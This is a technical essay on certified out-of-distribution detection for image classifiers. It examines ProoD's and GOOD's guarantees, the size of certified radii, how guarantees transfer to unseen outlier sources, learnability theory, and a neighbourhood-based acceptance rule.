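ProoD has certified balls near the data, and a constraint on its discriminator adds a guarantee far from the data. Let $h(x)$ be the values of the discriminator's last hidden layer and $g(x)=\langle w,h(x)\rangle+b$ its output. The theorem assumes that the last hidden layer uses an ordinary ReLU, not a leaky one, and that every weight in $w$ is negative. For large enough $\beta$, the ray $\beta x$ stays in one linear region, where $h(\beta x)=\beta Ux+e$ for some matrix $U$ and vector $e$. If $Ux\ne0$, then the predicted probability $p_k(\beta x)$ of each of the $K$ classes tends to $1/K$ as $\beta\to\infty$.

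A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no component of $\beta Ux+e$ can decrease without limit as $\beta$ grows, which means every component of $Ux$ must be zero or positive. Since $Ux$ is not zero, at least one hidden unit grows without limit. Its weight is negative and no other unit can offset its effect, so $g$ goes to minus infinity, $q$ goes to zero and the upper bound on the confidence falls to $1/K$.

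With hidden values $0.2\beta+1$ and 3, weights of −0.5 and −1, and $b=6$, the output is $g=2.5-0.1\beta$. For ten classes, confidence is capped at 84% for $\beta=10$, 17% for $\beta=50$ and 10.05% for $\beta=100$. If the first weight were +0.5 instead, $g$ would rise with $\beta$ and the discriminator's in-distribution probability would approach 1. A leaky ReLU would also allow $g$ to grow, because a hidden value could go to minus infinity and be multiplied by a negative weight.

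Under this constraint, every active unit in the last hidden layer lowers $g$, which counts against the input being in-distribution, so $g$ can never exceed $b$. Meinke and colleagues start training with $b=3$ because an initial value of 0 can cause problems early on. They noticed no loss of accuracy or detection performance from the constraint.

If $Ux=0$, the hidden layer stops changing and $q$ stays constant. The confidence still cannot approach 1, because $g\le b$, but it need not fall to $1/K$. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions by maximizing $g$ on spheres of radius 100 and then 1,000, with 20,000 gradient steps on each. In all 100 directions they found, $q$ eventually decayed to zero.

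They also measured the confidence of several CIFAR-10 models while moving away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions. Only ProoD and GOOD approached uniform confidence over the classes, while the other models became fully confident. No theorem explains GOOD's behaviour. In every distant region they examined, all units in its last hidden layer were inactive, so its output was constant. Hein and colleagues had thought this exception implausible under normal training, but the interval loss around outliers seems to produce it. GOOD could still become overconfident in an untested direction.

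### What a limit is worth

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Scaling up an image with even one pure white pixel takes it outside the valid range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats the point. The objection also applies to the remedies. ProoD's theorem gives no distance at which the confidence becomes low, so it implies nothing about any valid image.

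Networks can also be overconfident on images within the valid pixel range. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise images back into this range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of them. The theorem does not cover these clipped images, because they no longer lie on the original rays. At the median CIFAR-10 scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of an image's values to exactly 1, leaving it almost white with scattered darker specks. A network's behaviour far outside the valid range is a poor guide to its behaviour on valid images. With ACET on CIFAR-100, none of the clipped images got more than 95% confidence, even though the network became certain outside the range at a scaling factor no larger than the ordinary network needed.

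Distance from the training data is also a poor measure of how dangerous many outliers are. A scan of an unfamiliar disease, like the chimpanzee, can lie close to the training data because it may match ordinary scans in almost every pixel. CCU's low adversarial AUCs on real images show that a guarantee in the limit of large distance provides little protection against such outliers.

The case for the theorem is that it removes a proven defect with almost no downside, and that many inputs outside image recognition have no natural bounds. A sensor can fail and return an enormous value, or someone can enter millimetres where the model expects metres. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts the responses of single cells, relies on a limit theorem of this kind. As inputs get farther away, its ReLU encoder maps them to more distant points, where a density model assigns almost no probability, so the evidence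 behind the prediction falls to zero.

The guarantee is useful for such data, though checking that each measurement lies within the range seen in training would catch the same errors without any theorem. The range check misses unusual combinations of individually ordinary values, but the guarantee does not limit the confidence those inputs receive either, because they are not far from the training data.

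## How large the certified regions are

For valid images, an operator who wants a guarantee has to rely on the certified balls, so their size matters.

### Radii in brightness steps

The table gives each radius in the brightness steps of an ordinary image file (1/255 each) and compares it with 8/255, the standard radius in much of the adversarial robustness literature.

| Method | In-distribution data | Norm | Radius | Brightness steps | Multiple of 8/255 |
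|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | MNIST digits | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.3 | 76.5 | 9.6 |
| GOOD | SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.03 | 7.7 | 0.96 |
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Restricted ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| DISTRO | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| DISTRO | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | varies (noise level 0.12) | – | – |

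At a radius of 0.01, an attacker who submits an ordinary 8-bit image can change each pixel value by at most two steps in either direction. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose this radius for CIFAR-10 because the changes are hardly visible. They also chose their training settings for stability, so the radii partly reflect the limits of interval training.

Meinke and colleagues call a radius of 0.01 a relatively weak threat model, which is true for CIFAR, but typical radii differ between datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists typical attack radii of 0.1 for MNIST, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet. ProoD's radius on Restricted ImageNet is therefore twice the typical one, and GOOD's radius on digits is three times the typical one.

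### Testing at a larger radius

Interval bounds are valid for a ball of any radius, not just the training radius, so both teams also tested their trained networks on larger balls. Each cell gives the guaranteed AUC and then the adversarial AUC, in percent.

| Network | In-distribution data | Test outliers | At the training radius | At the larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-100 | MNIST | Clothing | 78.0 / 96.5 (0.3) | 48.8 / 92.0 (0.4) |
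| GOOD-100 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 97.3 / 97.7 (0.03) | 80.6 / 91.7 (0.06) |
| GOOD-80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 42.3 / 48.2 (0.01) | 32.6 / 36.0 (0.03) |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 46.1 / 46.8 (0.01) | 39.2 / 41.0 (8/255) |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.3 / 17.4 (0.01) | 13.7 / 14.1 (8/255) |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 57.5 / 58.0 (0.01) | 42.8 / 45.0 (8/255) |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 65.7 / 66.2 (0.01) | 56.0 / 58.7 (8/255) |

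The CIFAR guarantees fall by only 4 to 10 points when the radius triples. A plausible reason is that training on interval bounds pushes many hidden units well below zero around outliers, so they stay inactive for some distance beyond the training radius. These small losses are less impressive because the guarantees were already below 50%. The guarantee for Flowers starts higher and falls by almost 15 points.

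On MNIST, when the radius grows by a third, the guarantee falls by 29 points and the adversarial AUC by less than 5, so most of the guarantee's drop may come from looser bounds rather than a weaker detector.

Adversarially trained networks lose more of their robustness as the radius grows. In the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the adversarial AUC of ACET for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 74.5% at radius 0.01 to 34.5% at 0.03. GOOD-90 is provably more robust at the larger radius, with a guaranteed AUC of 43.0%, although ACET looked far better at the smaller one. The ATOM network that Meinke and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 showed a similar reversal. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, its adversarial AUC dropped from 50.3% to 10.4%, below ProoD's guarantee of 13.7%. A ranking of defenses at one small radius can therefore be wrong at the larger radius customarily used.

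### The same number under two norms

For a change $v$ to an image with $d$ pixel values, the two norms satisfy

$$\|v\|_\infty\;\le\;\|v\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\|v\|_\infty.$$

For CIFAR, the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01 are at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.55 from its center. The largest $\ell_2$ ball that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.01, because an $\ell_2$ attacker can put the whole perturbation into one pixel value. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the corners are 3.9 away, and the largest $\ell_2$ ball inside still has a radius of 0.01.

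The conversion loses just as much in the other direction. At DISTRO's noise level of 0.12, an image whose leading class has an averaged probability of 0.9 keeps its label within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.154. Within that distance, an attacker could change one pixel value by 39 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by 0.7 of a step each, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

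Franco and colleagues acknowledge that their $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ figures are not directly comparable, and suggest counting only $\ell_2$ radii of at least $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$, which is 0.55 for $\epsilon=0.01$. No image could meet this condition in their setup, because 10,000 noisy copies per image limit the radius to about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.38 at their noise level. Reaching 0.55 would take about 3.6 million copies per image, all assigned to the same class. With $\sigma=0.25$, 10,000 copies would be enough, but only for images whose leading class has at least 98.7% probability under this heavier noise.

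### Ordinary changes that leave the ball

Small $\ell_\infty$ balls exclude many changes that a person would barely notice. For example, brightening a picture uniformly by 0.02, or about five steps, moves every pixel value twice as far as the CIFAR radius allows.

A one-pixel shift usually moves an image well outside the certified ball. Where a dark object with value 0.2 borders a bright background with value 0.8, the shift changes values along the edge by 0.6, which is sixty times the radius. Even in a smooth ramp from black to white across the 32 columns of a CIFAR image, neighbouring values differ by about 0.03, so the shifted image is still outside the ball. A larger radius helps little. GOOD allows changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, but shifting a white letter on a black background by one pixel can change values by 1.0.

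A shifted or brightened picture is another outlier, and anyone can compute a new certificate for it. This takes little computation for simple families of changes. Eleven balls of radius 0.01, centred on copies with brightness changes of −0.10, −0.08 and so on up to 0.10, cover every uniform brightness change of up to 0.11. Covering the same brightness changes for all shifts of up to two pixels in each direction takes 275 balls. But each ball needs its own certificate, and a low bound for the original picture does not guarantee a low bound for its shifted copy.

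### Distances between real images

Whether a radius is small also depends on how far apart real images are. Yang and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every training image to its nearest neighbour from a different class. The table lists the smallest of these distances beside the certified radius.

| Dataset | Closest pair from different classes | Certified radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
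| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.03 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.01 | 21 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.01 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, which are duplicates or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also contains a few such images. *OCCAM* (2024) reports similar gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet under several norms, both for the images themselves and for the features that three different networks extract from them.

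Yang and colleagues use these gaps to prove that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle. If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and robust at radius $r$. An attacker can move an image by at most $r$, so the image stays at least as close to its own class as to any other.

The argument also applies to outliers, under a weaker condition, because only the outliers are perturbed. Suppose every outlier is more than $\epsilon$ away from every in-distribution input, and the score is the negative distance to the nearest in-distribution input. Then every in-distribution input scores 0, every point within $\epsilon$ of an outlier scores below 0, and the worst-case AUC is 100%. If the distances from CIFAR-100 images to CIFAR-10 images resemble those between CIFAR-10 classes, a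 perfect detector exists at radii far above 0.01.

That is a substantial assumption, because Yang and colleagues measured distances within each dataset, not between outliers and in-distribution images. They also caution that gaps in a finite sample do not prove that the underlying distributions are separate. In addition, the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest single difference between two images, so a large distance doesn't mean that they look different. A photograph and a copy of it shifted by one pixel can be 0.6 apart, almost three times the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes.

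Even if a robust detector exists, training may not find it. Computing the score above requires knowing every possible in-distribution input, not just the training images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes an image that is well separated from other classes but even further from the other images of its own class. A nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies such an image even though the classes don't overlap. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training radius less than a fifth of the one based on class separation. In a two-dimensional example, the best radius was about twice the one based on separation, so class separation is a poor guide to choosing a training radius.

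### Counting the balls

Certifying every possible CIFAR-sized image one ball at a time would be hopeless. Each ball of radius 0.01 is a cube with sides of 0.02, so it takes 50 of them to span the range of a single pixel value. Covering all combinations of 3,072 values takes

$$50^{3072}\approx10^{5219}$$

balls. GOOD's 50 million training outliers supply fewer than $10^8$. Even for MNIST, with 784 pixel values and a radius of 0.3, covering the space takes $2^{784}\approx10^{236}$ balls.

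The count is correct, but it is a poor measure of how well a detector works, because a network can be right in regions where it has no certificate. ProoD has a clean AUC of 98.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, although it never trained on SVHN's house numbers and the balls around its training outliers cover a negligible part of the input space. The same calculation would make every image classifier look unreliable, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images classify 95% of new ones correctly.

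Volume is also a poor measure of difficulty. Tripling the radius multiplies a ball's volume by about $10^{1466}$, but it lowered GOOD-80's guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 by less than 10 points. Almost all of the input space is images that look like static, which matter little in practice. GOOD-80's guaranteed AUC is 95.3% on uniform noise but 42.3% on CIFAR-100, whose images occupy a tiny part of the space.

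The count does rule out extending the guarantee to all images by adding training outliers until their balls fill the space. Any protection outside the balls has to come from how the network generalises.

### Why the radius cannot simply grow

If small balls leave so much uncovered, an obvious response is to enlarge them. The MNIST experiments, with their radius of 0.3, illustrate the difficulties. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested their digit classifier on several kinds of outliers, including handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection. These are the AUCs of GOOD-100 in percent:

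| Test outliers | Clean | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten characters from 20 alphabets | 98.6 | 50.7 | 1.8 |
| Printed letters A to J | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Clothing | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures in grey | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

The network distinguishes unaltered letters from digits very well, with confidence averaging 27.1% on letters and 98.4% on digits. Outlier exposure averages 87.9% on letters. But the certified upper limit on the network's confidence around the letters averages 99.2%, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

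Some of the balls may contain real digits, in which case no detector could do well. If none do, the problem is this network or the bounds.

Some letters and digits certainly overlap. People cannot always tell a handwritten "l" or "i" from a 1, and GOOD-100 gives these two letters its highest average confidence. If a ball around a letter contains a real digit, the letter's highest score within the ball is at least that digit's score, and a typical digit outscores about half of all digits. So if a share $q$ of the letters have a typical digit in their balls, the worst-case AUC of any detector is at most about $1-q/2$. For overlap to explain the fall to 53.8%, about 92% of the letters would need a digit within 0.3. That seems unlikely, since even digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart in the training set, although letters could be closer to digits than that.

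A thought experiment also suggests that overlap is not the main cause. In a black and white picture, an attacker with a radius of 0.3 can raise black pixels from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower white pixels from 1 to at least 0.7, so rounding every value to 0 or 1 would undo the attack. In real scans, some of the grey pixels along the edges of strokes would flip, but most of each letter would survive. A detector that rounds its input first might therefore keep much of its clean performance at this radius.

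The drop from 99.0% to 53.8% is probably mostly a weakness of the network, because the attacks found actual high-scoring images that are unlikely to be real digits. The remaining 50 points between the adversarial and guaranteed AUCs could plausibly come from either loose bounds or failed attacks. Attacks may have failed because the gradient is exactly zero around most MNIST outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues had to start some attacks from copies with increased contrast to get a nonzero gradient.

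The results for printed letters and grey photographs show that interval bounds can still be useful at 0.3. Handwritten characters are harder, probably because they consist of the same thin strokes as the digits, so the units that recognise digits are likely to be active, or nearly active, around a letter. The network cannot keep these units inactive there as easily as it can around a photograph.

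Larger balls also made training harder. Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced the weight of the outlier loss from 1 to 0.3 on MNIST because higher weights made training unstable at this radius. GOOD-100 was 98.7% accurate, compared with 99.4% for ordinary training, so it made about twice as many errors.

A better network or a tighter proof cannot help when the ball around an outlier contains valid inputs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) addresses the tension between two errors. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the meaning of the input does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. Certificates around outliers protect against excessive sensitivity, but if a ball around the letter "l" contains a genuine 1, proving low confidence throughout the ball also proves that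 the detector gives low confidence to a real digit.

A single radius for a whole dataset therefore has to be small enough for the outliers closest to the in-distribution data, even if most of the others could have much larger balls. The quantile version of GOOD relaxes this crudely by setting the radius to zero for the hardest training outliers in each batch. A natural refinement would be to increase the radius with an outlier's distance from the in-distribution data, but this would first need a better measure of distance than the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which two versions of the same picture can be far apart.

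## What guarantees around known outliers imply for novel inputs

Every certified ball is centred on a known outlier, but an operator must also handle inputs that nobody has collected. How much the published guarantees help with those inputs depends on which of three claims we mean. Let the detector accept an input when its score is at least $t$.

| Claim | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Local bound | $\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}s(z')<t$ for one given outlier $z$ |
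| Source average | $P_{z\sim Q}\big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}s(z')<t\big]\ge 1-\beta$ for one source $Q$ |
| Universal promise | $\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}s(z')<t$ for every outlier $z$ |

A local bound is mathematically proven for one image, familiar or new, but may be too high to be useful. A source average applies to the next image from a collection $Q$ and relies on a sample from that collection. Only the universal guarantee covers images from sources that nobody has thought of.

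One reviewer of the GOOD paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues, published at NeurIPS, considered the phrase "worst case OOD detection" its main weakness, because it suggests a universal guarantee while the proofs cover only balls around specific outliers. The reviewer added that the method might in principle give no extra robustness on outliers from new datasets, and found it remarkable that it seemed to help there in practice. After the authors replied, the reviewer raised the score from 5 to 8 but still recommended a different name, since the training outliers may not represent those met in use. The published abstract still refers to worst-case guarantees, though it mentions the ball around each outlier.

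Certificates were often low for unfamiliar test outliers, which is evidence that the guarantees transfer. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on 80 Million Tiny Images because they wanted outliers that cover basically any image a classifier could be given. With house numbers as the in-distribution data, the guarantees were nearly perfect for photographs from other collections, including CIFAR-100 and classroom images. Meinke and colleagues likewise conclude that ProoD's guarantees generalise to unseen distributions.

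Some of these tests are easier than they sound. CIFAR-100, for example, comes from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its images were removed before training, but millions of others collected in the same way remained, so the detector had trained on images from the same source. Classroom images are a better test because they come from a separate collection, though they are still photographs. The digit classifier had the same training outliers, and its guarantee was nearly perfect for grey photographs but almost worthless for handwritten letters. Letters also resemble digits far more than photographs do, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of that drop. The results are good evidence that the guarantees transfer from photographs to other photographs, but weak evidence that they transfer to other kinds of input.

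### What a sample of outliers supports

Suppose a researcher draws $n$ outliers at random from $Q$ and finds that a share $\hat p$ of them have a certified cap below $t$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share $p$ for the whole source satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

with 95% confidence. For 1,000 outliers the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so if 70% of the sample have such a cap, the share for the source is between about 66% and 74%. If all 1,000 have one, a sharper calculation applies. A source in which 0.3% of the outliers lack a sufficient cap would produce such a sample only 5% of the time, so the true failure rate is at most about 0.3%.

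The 4.3-point margin also applies to a guaranteed AUC if the in-distribution test images are held fixed, because each outlier then contributes a number between 0 and 1, the share of those images that score above its cap. Meinke and colleagues used 1,000 outliers for most of their CIFAR tests, 300 for the classrooms (a margin of 7.8 points) and 400 for each collection tested against Restricted ImageNet (6.8 points). ProoD's guaranteed AUC for flowers, 57.5% on the sample, could therefore be anywhere from 51% to 64% for the whole source.

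None of this carries over to another source. If a share $w$ of future outliers comes from a new source, the overall certified share can be anywhere from $(1-w)p$ to $(1-w)p+w$. With $p=90\%$ and $w=20\%$, the range is 72% to 92%, and a larger sample from $Q$ would not narrow it.

Test results support statistical conclusions about new sources only if the sources themselves are sampled. If test collections were random draws from a population of sources and a detector did well on all four it was tested on, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it does well on at least 47% of sources. To raise that figure to 95% at the same confidence, the detector would have to do well on 59 out of 59 collections. But researchers choose their collections by hand, often because other papers have used them, so they cannot draw even this weak conclusion.

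### Where transfer fails

Meinke and colleagues also tested ProoD on smooth noise (blurred random pixels), which had been difficult for GOOD. The table gives AUCs in percent at radius 0.01.

| In-distribution data | Discriminator alone, clean | Discriminator alone, guaranteed | ProoD, clean | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.2 | 49.7 | 99.9 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.6 | 26.4 | 98.9 | 9.0 |
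| Restricted ImageNet | 81.0 | 74.0 | 98.6 | 52.7 |

An AUC of 29.6% means the CIFAR-100 discriminator scores smooth noise higher than a genuine image about 70% of the time, even without an attack. The certificate correctly shows that an attacker could lower the AUC by at most another 3.2 points, but the detector is already wrong about most of these outliers.

A guarantee is useful on a new source only if the score is low at the outliers themselves and provably stays low around them. On smooth noise, the CIFAR-100 discriminator does not score the outliers themselves low enough, although its score hardly rises nearby. On handwritten letters, GOOD's digit classifier has a clean AUC of 99.0% but a guaranteed AUC of only 3.3%. Good detection of unaltered images from a new source is therefore not evidence of tight bounds there, or vice versa.

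The failure would have been hard to predict. The same discriminator has guaranteed AUCs between 52% and 67% on its three photographic test collections, and the CIFAR-10 discriminator, trained with the same outliers, scores twice as high on smooth noise without an attack. The CIFAR-100 discriminator may have learned to recognise the training outliers by some property such as fine texture, which smooth noise lacks. In the full ProoD detector, the classifier masks this problem only when the inputs are not attacked.

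Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a detector's dependence on the choice of outliers is fundamental. Training a network to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, and features that reveal one kind of outlier often do not reveal another.

They tested this on four networks trained on ImageNet. They used the outliers to choose the directions in feature space that best separated one outlier collection from the in-distribution data, then computed the Mahalanobis distance from those directions alone. This raised the AUC by more than ten points on average. But in one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of unfamiliar object classes, made the detector considerably worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. A developer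 therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing which outliers will arrive.

Training a network on some outliers only partly helps it detect new ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in an extra outlier class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure on a broader collection, detection improved for most outliers from new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training images.

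The keyboard experiment is an extreme case, because its two outlier classes are far less varied than the photographs used for GOOD or ProoD. The gains on most test collections show that outlier exposure generalises, though unevenly. These experiments don't require Li and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the whole approach is misconceived. Their results still matter for certificates, because the perturbation ball around an outlier includes the outlier itself, so the worst-case AUC can never exceed the clean AUC. In another of their experiments, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks separated those classes from dogs with a Mahalanobis AUC of 53.7%, so no certificate for that score could guarantee a higher AUC.

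Low confidence can also extend to inputs that the classifier should handle. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% on images that showed the ten familiar classes with a changed appearance.

### Unanticipated outliers that are already in the data

A developer can get a guarantee for unanticipated kinds of outliers if those outliers already occur, unlabelled, in the data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that identifies insects in freshwater samples. The scientists have a clean set of known species and a second, unlabelled set that contains some unknown species. They don't know which specimens belong to unknown species, but they can estimate how many do.

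Let $\pi$ be the share of outliers in the unlabelled set. Write $G_{\text{in}}(t)$, $G_{\text{mix}}(t)$ and $G_{\text{out}}(t)$ for the shares of clean inputs, unlabelled inputs and outliers with a score of at least $t$. Since the unlabelled set is a mixture,

$$G_{\text{out}}(t)=\frac{G_{\text{mix}}(t)-(1-\pi)\,G_{\text{in}}(t)}{\pi}.$$

Suppose $\pi=0.1$ and a threshold accepts 95% of the clean set and 86.5% of the unlabelled set. Known species account for $0.9\times95=85.5$ percentage points, which leaves 1 point for the outliers. Outliers make up a tenth of the unlabelled set, so the threshold accepts 10% of them. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of outliers accepted is no more than a target $q$.

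The division by $\pi$ magnifies sampling error. If the measured 86.5% is off by one point, the estimate of 10% is off by ten. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the detector accepts at most a share $q+\gamma$ of future outliers if each of the two sets contains more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\!\Big(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\Big)\,\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\Big)^2$$

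inputs. To catch at least 90% of the outliers with 95% confidence, taking $q=\gamma=0.05$, each set needs about 7,900 inputs if half of the unlabelled set are outliers, 315,000 if a tenth are, and 35 million if one in a hundred are. In simulations with at most 10,000 inputs per set, the detector often missed its target when outliers were rare, as the theory predicts.

The guarantee holds even if the underlying detector is poor, but a poor detector will reject many genuine inputs to meet it. An upper bound on $\pi$ can replace the exact value if, at every threshold, inputs from the clean set pass at least as often as those from the unlabelled set, though using the bound causes more false alarms. The critical assumption is that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set. Their proportion may change, but the guarantee does not cover new kinds of outlier, such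 as a species that first reaches the river next year.

An attacker who alters inputs would also break this assumption, but the theorem can be combined with certificates. The developer computes the certified cap on the score over the ball for every input in both sets, then applies the subtraction to the caps instead of the scores. This estimates the share of outliers with a cap of at least $t$. An attacker can raise an outlier's score to $t$ only if its cap is at least $t$, so a threshold chosen this way limits the share of outliers from that source that any attack within the radius can disguise. The developer has to collect the unlabelled set before anyone attacks it. For ProoD, such a threshold would again mean rejecting many genuine images.

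### Learning without any outliers

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether detection can be learned from in-distribution data alone. Each problem in their framework pairs in-distribution data with a source of outliers. They call detection learnable over a family of problems if one method's expected error approaches the best its class of models can achieve, at a single rate that holds for every problem in the family.

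Detection is provably not learnable over the family of all possible problems by any class of models that can divide inputs into accepted and rejected in more than one way. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either in-distribution or outliers. Suppose that 10% of handwritten digits and 20% of outliers are identical plain strokes, and that everything else is easy to tell apart. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs are outliers, accepting strokes gives an error of $0.2\pi$ and rejecting them gives $0.1(1-\pi)$. Accepting is better when $\pi$ is below a third, and rejecting is better above that. The learner cannot determine $\pi$ from any amount of in-distribution data, so it cannot determine which choice is better.

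*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility results for the AUC as well, even though the AUC doesn't depend on $\pi$. Overlap is still a problem. For example, suppose half of the in-distribution inputs are strokes and half are rings, while one outlier source produces only strokes and another only rings.

| Score | AUC against strokes | AUC against rings |
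|---|---|---|
| Rings above strokes | 75% | 25% |
| Strokes above rings | 25% | 75% |
| Both equal | 50% | 50% |

For each source, the best score achieves 75%, but any score the learner picks achieves at most 50% on one of the sources. Training on outliers from the stroke source would lead the learner to rank rings above strokes, which is the worst choice if rings arrive later.

The 2022 paper proves that detection is still not learnable across the full set of problems without overlap if the class of models meets three conditions. For every input, the class contains a model that rejects it. The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can divide in every possible way. There is also no limit on the number of inputs that a model in the class can accept. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number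 of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images technically meet that last condition, because the number of possible CIFAR-sized images is finite ($256^{3072}\approx10^{7398}$). With enough data, the training set would contain every possible in-distribution image, and a learner could reject everything else. But this gives no reason for optimism when the training set has 50,000 images.

The theorems cover learners trained without outliers, so they don't apply directly to GOOD or ProoD. They also don't rule out success on narrower families. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when the outliers differ clearly from the in-distribution images in both class and style, which fits the good results for distinguishing photographs from house numbers. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

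Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which is weaker than uniform learnability because it does not require one sample size for all cases. This weaker standard can help where the obstacle is the amount of data, but not with the strokes and rings, where even unlimited in-distribution data would not identify the outlier source.

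### A rule that covers outliers nobody has seen

One guarantee against disguise does hold for every outlier that the detector would reject unaltered, including outliers from unknown sources. It comes from checking the neighbourhood of each incoming input instead of the neighbourhoods of known outliers. The detector accepts $x$ only if

$$\min_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}s(x')\ge t.$$

Suppose an attacker changes any outlier $z$ with $s(z)<t$ into some $z'$ at a distance of at most $\epsilon$. Distance is symmetric, so the ball around $z'$ contains $z$. Since $z$ scores below $t$, the detector rejects $z'$. The proof uses only the score of $z$, so it holds whether or not anyone has seen $z$ or anything like it.

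Suppose a one-dimensional input $x$ has a score of 0.2 below $x=1$ and 0.9 from there on, with $t=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. A plain threshold accepts everything from 1 upwards, so an attacker can get an outlier at 0.95 accepted by moving it to 1. The rule accepts only inputs from 1.1 upwards.

| Input | Plain threshold | Neighbourhood rule | Rule, after the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier at 0.95 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
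| Outlier at 1.05 | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Outlier at 1.30 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Genuine input at 1.04 | accepted | rejected | – |

The outlier at 1.05 shows exactly which inputs have protection. The rule rejects it when unaltered, but an attacker can move it to 1.15 and get it accepted. Protection extends only to outliers that score below $t$ themselves, and those that the plain threshold misses may still get through. For any source $Q$, known or unknown,

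$$P_{z\sim Q}\big[\text{some attack on }z\text{ succeeds}\big]\le P_{z\sim Q}\big[s(z)\ge t\big].$$

An attack within the radius therefore cannot raise the share of accepted outliers above the share the plain threshold accepts without an attack. For a novel source, however, the threshold could accept anything up to 100% of outliers even without an attack. The CIFAR-100 discriminator, for example, would still give smooth noise high scores.

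The main drawback, as with the genuine input at 1.04, is that an in-distribution input is now accepted only if its score is high throughout its ball, and the detector has to prove this for every input it receives. A certificate gives a lower bound on the score over the ball, and the guarantee still holds if the detector accepts only when that bound is at least $t$. With a loose bound, the detector rejects more genuine inputs but still accepts no protected outlier. An attack that only searches the ball for low scores can't replace the certificate, because it might miss the original outlier.

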